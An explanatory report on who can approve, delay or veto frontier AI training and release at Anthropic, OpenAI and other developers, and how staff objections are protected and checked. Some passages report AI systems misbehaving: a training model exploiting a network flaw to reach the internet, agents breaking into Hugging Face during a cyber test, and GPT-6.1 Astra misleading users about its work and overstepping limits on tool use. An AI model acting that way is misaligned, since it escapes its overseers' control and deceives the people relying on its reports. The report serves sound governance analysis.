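# Safety sign-off and internal objection at AI developers: who can say no, how they are protected, and how outsiders can check

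## What sign-off and objection roles are

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide several times in a model's life whether it is safe enough for the next step. A sign-off role gives its holder a formal part in one of those decisions. For example, an officer may have to approve a training run, a staff group may review test results, or a committee of directors may be able to delay a launch. An objection role gives its holder a formal way to oppose the decision. Some objectors have the job of arguing the other side, while others are ordinary employees who use whatever channel the company offers to raise something they think is wrong.

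Aviation and nuclear power have used formal safety approvals for decades. At AI developers, the roles are only a few years old, and the companies wrote most of the rules themselves, so they can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first set of rules in September 2023. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth, and five of the nine versions date from 2026.

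### The documents behind a decision

Developers usually set out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to proceed. The risks are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously in harmful ways. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. Much of a typical framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to a defined step, such as adding safeguards, if tests show that a model has reached a defined level of capability.

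Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. People have to judge both whether a model has that capability and whether the risks have been reduced enough. Rules with numerical thresholds also require judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose criterion for deployment is that the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The same developer allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

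Many of these measures began as voluntary promises, and some now help developers meet legal requirements. OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic still describes its own policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements elsewhere.

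A system card is the report a developer publishes when it launches a model. It describes the tests the developer ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities, along with the results and the safeguards it added. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that only its staff use. In it, the company has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of carrying on justify the risks.

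### One model from training to release

In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

Somebody first approves the training run, which commits a great deal of computing power. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A model can acquire dangerous skills or bad habits during this part, long before anyone outside the company has heard of it, so one approval at the start may not be enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on the framework that would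 make this a rule. Objections at this stage would come from people close to the run, such as a researcher who notices the model cheating on its tasks or a security engineer who doubts that the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the model operates, will contain it.

The next approval point comes when employees begin to use the model for their own work. Outsiders easily overlook it because nothing has launched, but the model may now be writing the company's code and using its systems, where it can do damage without being released. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases. It allows continued development and internal use where the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is within acceptable levels, and the company documents its justification for accepting that risk. Anthropic can publish its explanation after internal use begins. If it puts a markedly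 riskier model into internal use between two Risk Reports, the later report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The next stage is release. Testers finish their evaluations, reviewers give an opinion, someone with authority approves the launch, and the developer publishes the system card. An objector may dispute the tests, the safeguards or the final weighing of risk against benefit. Developers sometimes decide against release at this point. In 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

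A developer may also reconsider its approval after launch. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has committed to reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting them. An employee who finds a flaw in the original tests six months later therefore still has a decision to challenge.

### Five powers

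Company documents often use vague verbs to describe people's roles in these decisions. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" a staff advisory group and "overseen by" a board committee. Those words alone don't make clear whether either body can stop anything. It helps to distinguish between the powers to advise, certify, escalate, hold and veto.

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to reject. Under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, could recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership made the final decision.

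To certify is to sign a statement that some condition holds, for instance that the safeguards meet the framework's standard. A certifier has sign-off authority if a launch cannot go ahead without the signature, because declining to sign then blocks the launch. Otherwise, a missing signature only leaves the record incomplete. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, must approve each Risk Report and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate.

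Escalation means taking a question past the decision-maker to someone more senior, such as the board. It informs someone who may be able to act, but a release can still go ahead while the directors are reading the complaint.

A hold delays a decision until someone has considered the objection, though that person may then go ahead anyway. One of OpenAI's monitoring rules works similarly, with an automated alert in place of a human objector. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The training run in the article's title was "on hold" in a looser sense, because OpenAI had chosen to wait while it gathered more evidence and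 could end the wait when it was satisfied.

A veto is a refusal that stops a decision and that the person refused cannot override alone. A full board or a controlling shareholder can still overcome most corporate vetoes, if only by replacing the person who holds one. Anthropic has a limited veto of this kind. It applies when a decision to proceed rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve it by themselves.

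Formal power can differ from real influence. An adviser whose advice the chief executive always follows may matter more than a committee that has never used its veto. But it makes sense to start with the formal rules, because outsiders can read them and mostly cannot observe influence.

### Five questions to ask of any role

The same questions apply to an officer, a committee or a complaints channel:

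1. What can it stop? The answer may be a training run, internal use, a release, or nothing.
2. Who appoints and removes its holder? A veto is worth less if the person it restrains can dismiss the person who uses it.
3. What protects the holder? Protection can come from a statute, a contract or a company promise, and these differ a good deal in who can enforce them.
4. What record does an objection leave? A remark in a meeting may leave none. A dated entry with a written reply is much harder to deny later.
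5. Who outside can see that record? A regulator, an auditor and the public might each see a different part of it, or none of it.

Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy does better on some of these questions than on others. A report does not stop anything by itself. Any member of staff can file one, anonymously if they prefer, so nobody appoints the objector. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. Anthropic promises to protect reporters from retaliation. Its internal record is fairly good, because it documents each report and the findings, and updates the board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not. The channel does much worse on the last question. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company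 must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

### Employment at will

Protection matters especially in the United States because most of the staff concerned work there under employment at will. The employer can dismiss them at any time without grounds, unless its motive is illegal, and they can leave just as freely. The National Conference of State Legislatures describes this as the presumption in every state except Montana. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where the labour code lets either side end a job of no specified term by giving notice (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). The employer can also change the terms of the job, so an objector can keep the post but lose pay or benefits.

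At-will employment is a default that a contract can replace with a fixed term or a requirement of good cause for dismissal. US companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior people, so most researchers and engineers are employed at will. Courts and legislatures have also made exceptions. The most widely recognised one bars dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit perjury or for reporting accounting fraud. Other laws forbid retaliation against whistleblowers in particular fields.

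These exceptions mostly cover conduct that the law already prohibits or protects, and a safety objection often involves neither. A researcher who thinks a test was too weak to justify a release may be right about the danger but have no breach of law to report.

### Managers, the risk function and internal audit

Someone inside the company also has to check whether the approval process works. Older industries have a standard way to divide this work, the Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes. The first line is the managers and teams who build and sell the product, and they are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is a risk function that gives them expertise, monitors them and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of core operations, is independent of senior management,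 and reports directly to the board on whether the other two lines are doing their work.

For the imaginary model, the first line would be the people training and launching it, and the second would include the safety staff who question their conclusions. An internal auditor would check whether the required review took place before launch, what evidence the reviewers had, and whether anyone overrode them, but would not usually decide whether the model is dangerous. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things such an audit could examine.

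AI developers seem to have had little of this kind of checking. In his earlier *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett noted that big technology companies mostly had internal audit teams but often neglected the societal risks of AI, while medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. Three years later, Gomez and colleagues found that developers were commissioning outside tests of particular models and obtaining security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone was checking company governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture an audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

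### Why silence is hard to read

Two developers can publish the same reassuring system card and have no public dissent for different reasons. At one, nobody objected because the evidence for safety was good. At the other, two engineers objected, a manager moved them off the project, and their colleagues concluded that objecting was risky. An outsider can't tell from the published documents which company is which.

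Ordinary disclosure does little to help readers tell the two cases apart. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to cover threats, test results, safeguards and the company's reasoning, but not disagreement among its staff. Internal feedback on the report goes to the board and the Trust.

Sending outsiders into the company helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme was apparently much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One assessor, Apollo Research, published its terms, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with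 employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo's assignment covers the behaviour of models, not OpenAI's treatment of dissenting staff. Suppose an assessor were investigating the treatment of staff under the same terms, and an engineer said in an interview that her manager had suppressed her objection. The assessor could publish the claim only if the company attested to it or the assessor had independent proof, which would probably mean finding a written record of the objection.

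## Who approves training and release inside the company

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive takes part in the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic requires a second executive to share this decision, while OpenAI does not. Safety staff collect the evidence and make recommendations, but the chief executive who weighs them also has to raise money, keep customers and meet launch dates.

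### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic may revise the draft in response. It usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then approve the report and decide what should happen to any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

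The internal feedback goes with the report to its first recipients, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors should receive a critic's comment even if the drafters ignored it. The procedure does not require anyone to answer the comment.

The policy lists six duties for the RSO, and Anthropic can add others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant model development or deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments.
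3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.
5. Receive and deal with reports of possible noncompliance.
6. Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The second duty matters most when Anthropic launches a model, because Risk Reports don't come out with each release. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy contains no separate approval procedure for the analysis. The RSO's power over that launch therefore rests on the duty to approve "relevant" decisions. Training also has no fixed point at which a run must wait for a signature, so the RSO can block a run only if starting or continuing it counts as a relevant decision.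 The sixth duty lets the RSO interpret "relevant", so how many decisions need approval depends on how broadly the officer reads the word.

The policy doesn't cover what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto. But the policy also doesn't cover who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both alone, the veto is weak, because the chief executive could replace an RSO who blocked a launch.

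Anthropic's policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). In October 2024, the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan understands the models well and doesn't run sales, but he helps lead the research that his approval allows to continue, and he presumably owns a good deal of the company. Anthropic seems to have wanted someone senior enough to refuse the chief executive, but as a result the officer is not very independent of the business.

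These two executives also have more to judge than their predecessors did. The 2024 version of the policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has presented its strictest standards as industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone. It has also stopped listing the specific controls future models will need, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

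Anthropic still has a firm duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Whether the duty applies therefore depends partly on how its executives judge competitors' progress and safety.

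Approving a release can take considerable judgement. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged on its policy's version-history page that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

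### OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework starts with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators or experts trying to get dangerous help out of the model.

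A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. This report describes the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The SAG bases its recommendation on both reports.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation, makes the final decision, and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The framework calls this person "OpenAI Leadership".

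The SAG does decide a few things itself. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say on whether the framework covers a borderline model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

In most other respects, the SAG depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any decisions the group needs to make. The framework also explicitly allows leadership to make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Taken literally, this means a launch can go ahead against the group's advice or before it has given any.

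Under OpenAI's rules, the company documents the decisions of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the reasons for them. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who asked could find out that the company had launched a model against the SAG's advice.

The two companies also treat arguments from marginal risk differently. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably capable model without similar protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The chief executive or the designated person can approve the change. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument needs approval from the board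 and the Trust.

### Training and internal use at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers only some internal use. It applies to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the capability frontier. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful aims) before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development.

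OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, added in May 2026, did not create a new decision-maker. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. On continued development and internal use, it says only that a model "may be approved" and does not specify by whom.

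The stage-by-stage reviews in the November 2026 post go further because OpenAI now requires one before any internal deployment. Reviewers examine both the model and its safeguards.

This review may be harder than the one before release. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models in sandboxes on a cluster with no live internet access, because it can't yet rely on them to behave well. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the post by IT之家, says that once employees use a model for practical work, it may reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on live monitoring. Whoever approves internal deployment is in effect deciding that the model can be trusted with fewer restrictions.

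The post's wording about the SAG and the board committee is too loose to show who makes the decision. If the April 2025 rules still apply, the chief executive or someone acting for him decides. It's also possible that research managers clear most internal deployments and the SAG sees only the difficult ones.

The power to stop a training run is separate from the power to approve one. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It has also built a system called Control Room, which can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI put the control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch. This makes a stop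 order much easier to enforce. IT之家 does not report who may give that order.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI gave a broader reason than the breach, saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in a document dating largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026).

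OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. The new version could easily change who decides, so anyone relying on the April 2025 text should check whether it is still current.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Its guidelines also called for a halt to further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard it had applied. OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the Critical level before updating the framework.

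OpenAI may still have respected the substance of the rule. *Path to Astra* sets out safeguards for critical capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that when training runs fell short of the new requirements, however long it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, 2026). The framework doesn't explain who can lift such a hold.

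The status of the team that supplies the SAG with evidence is disputed. OpenAI (2025) said its preparedness team identifies, forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, the SAG may have the same powers as before but weaker evidence to work from, though outsiders have little way to tell.

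### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers give shorter accounts of who decides. The details come from frameworks they published in 2025 and may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company makes it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The September version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The February 2025 version gave examples of governance bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council. These committees spread the decision among several people, which could make it harder for one executive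 to push a launch through, but also for outsiders to work out who was responsible.

Meta's February 2025 framework had a leadership team decide whether a model could be developed or released. Research or product staff assessed the remaining risk, with help from other reviewers where needed. The leaders could approve the model, ask for more testing, or require further safeguards.

Microsoft assigned the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They received the test results and a recommendation, with arguments that the safeguards were adequate and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Of the seven companies, Microsoft came closest to giving the decision to people whose main job is governance, though this depends largely on who the delegates are.

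When a model crossed a critical threshold, Amazon's evaluators reported it to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president whose team was developing it. The security chief and the lawyers therefore heard about the problem at the same time as the executive who wanted to release the model. Senior leaders then reviewed the safeguards and decided whether to launch.

xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular risks. Its August 2025 framework did not clearly identify the person who approves a release.

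| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Does the decider answer for revenue? | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with staff feedback | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive yes; RSO less directly | Yes, for models that markedly raise certain risks |
| OpenAI (April 2025, with the November 2026 post) | SAG | Chief executive or designated person | Yes, for the chief executive | Yes, with a safety review before internal deployment |
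| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Unclear; depends on its members | Partly, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research or product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Probably | Partly, through approval of development |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Less directly | Not clearly |
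| Amazon (February 2025) | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Yes, at least in part | Not clearly |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners, in part | Not clearly identified | Unclear | Not clearly |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Around the time of GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He had heard about the missing approval from others. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version tested in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

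Microsoft at first denied it. A spokesman told the newspaper that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After the article came out, Microsoft said instead that Bing had run a small test using some results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

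Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, has said he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey gives an example in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. Hagey writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

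OpenAI has pointed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the company's March 2024 summary, concerns about product safety did not lead the directors to dismiss Altman. That finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether the approvals existed.

Microsoft's admission is the strongest evidence, because the company had nothing to gain by changing its story. The claim about the three features rests on a reporter's account of a conflict in which most participants had taken sides. But the admission alone shows how a body with sign-off authority can fail. The joint board could refuse approval, but it apparently had no control over the systems that served the model to users, so Microsoft could start a test without the board's approval. A company can also easily treat a small trial in one country as something less than a release.

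OpenAI's current rules would address some of this. The SAG decides whether the framework covers a borderline case, which should stop a product team from declaring its own test too small to count, but only if somebody tells the SAG about the test. Because OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG, a chief executive who skipped it might not be breaking the rules.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

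The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, was better at handling complex jobs on its own and was less inclined to give up when a task got hard. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* (2026) explains that it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes carried on with a task when it should have checked with the user, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it tried to use outside tools in cases where doing so could create safety risks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting with a hard task and respecting the limits on what the model may do. She said the company wants both, and this model "didn't quite meet the bar" on respecting limits.

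The Preparedness Framework covers failures of this kind fairly well. It requires a Safeguards Report on misalignment for any model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category. OpenAI can argue in the report that the model reliably follows instructions, and the framework lists lying to a user as an example of evidence against that claim. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If OpenAI rated Astra's successor at least High, the SAG should have received a report on these problems. That would be the normal route to a refusal, but there is no public confirmation that this is what happened.

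Jain explained the decision in public, but none of the coverage identifies who made it. Under the April 2025 rules, that would have been Altman or someone he designated. The coverage also leaves unclear what the SAG recommended, whether the directors had any part in the decision, what score would have been good enough, and whether anyone argued for going ahead.

If the SAG advised against release and Altman gave way despite wanting to launch, that would be good evidence that the group has influence beyond its formal powers. But Altman had his own reasons to wait, which makes the case much weaker evidence of what happens when the chief executive and the safety staff disagree. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, and days before the release decision it had halted training of its most capable models because of the September incident. The company says the halt and the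 release decision were separate, but another badly behaved model would have been an unusually damaging embarrassment that month.

It's also unclear whether the refusal is final. News reports described the release as cancelled or scrapped, but OpenAI has since said only that it needs more time, and Digital Trends reports that the company hopes to reuse the base model for future versions of GPT-6. The decision may therefore be a long delay in releasing much of the same technology.

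In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. He calls the choice "seemingly unilateral". The objection holds even if everyone at OpenAI acted well, because the same executives could have approved the model, and the public would have had no say in that either.

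## Board committees and trustees that can stop a release

Requiring a second decision above management partly answers Jackson's objection, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. At OpenAI, that role belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic, the directors share it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the business.

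A body above management can have a right to approve launches or a power to halt them. Under an approval right, a launch waits until the committee agrees, so indecision delays it. Under a power to halt, the launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so the committee must learn of it in time. OpenAI's committee has both powers on paper. Anthropic's safety policy gives its directors and trustees an approval right, but only over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

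### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The members were four directors, including Sam Altman, and five senior staff, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Altman and the five staff, six of the nine members, worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing. Altman was still on the committee when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

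The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other things, independent governance. OpenAI accepted this recommendation in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair of the four-member committee, with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman had left the committee.

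The new committee could delay a launch until management had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI said the committee held this authority "along with the full board", so it was not entirely clear whether its four members could stop a launch if the other directors wanted to proceed.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and took a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

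Two state officials could have opposed the change. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are all of humanity. In California the attorney general supervises charitable assets. Both agreed not to object, on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with OpenAI. They largely overlap on the committee:

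- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not to the company it oversees.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board and stays off the company's board, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
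- Within a year, a second Foundation director also had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board.

California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract and any material amendments.

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework at any time, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to leave the California agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Senior staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, so officials can ask what the committee has been doing.

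The agreement still has gaps. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't expressly need consent. If the Foundation tried to weaken the committee, the attorney general could presumably cite in court the clause under which the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. An employee who thought management had bypassed the committee probably couldn't sue, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement. The employee would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

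The agreement doesn't define "safety and security" either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions need the committee's approval.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

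### What the committee has done

In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said management had not pushed back.

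This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. Kolter has an interest in presenting it as effective, but he was testifying in court, and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. The quoted testimony leaves out which models were delayed, why, and for how long. He also spoke of requesting delays, while the agreements let the committee require them. As long as management accepts every request, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could enforce a delay.

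OpenAI appears never to have announced that the SSC refused or delayed a particular release. The company said it had chosen to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the decision the same way.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a much harder test because OpenAI had just rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. If the approval right works as the California agreement describes, the committee must have approved the launch or at least not blocked it. OpenAI seems not to have published what the members saw, whether they set conditions, or whether any of them disagreed. The members also had no updated Preparedness Framework to judge the model against.

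It's also unclear how much the committee hears about before a release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. No public information shows whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but its clearest power is over releases, and none of these decisions was about a release.

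### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models.

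His first public statement was unusually blunt for a new director. He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). The committee now has at least one member who seems likely to object if he thinks a release is dangerous.

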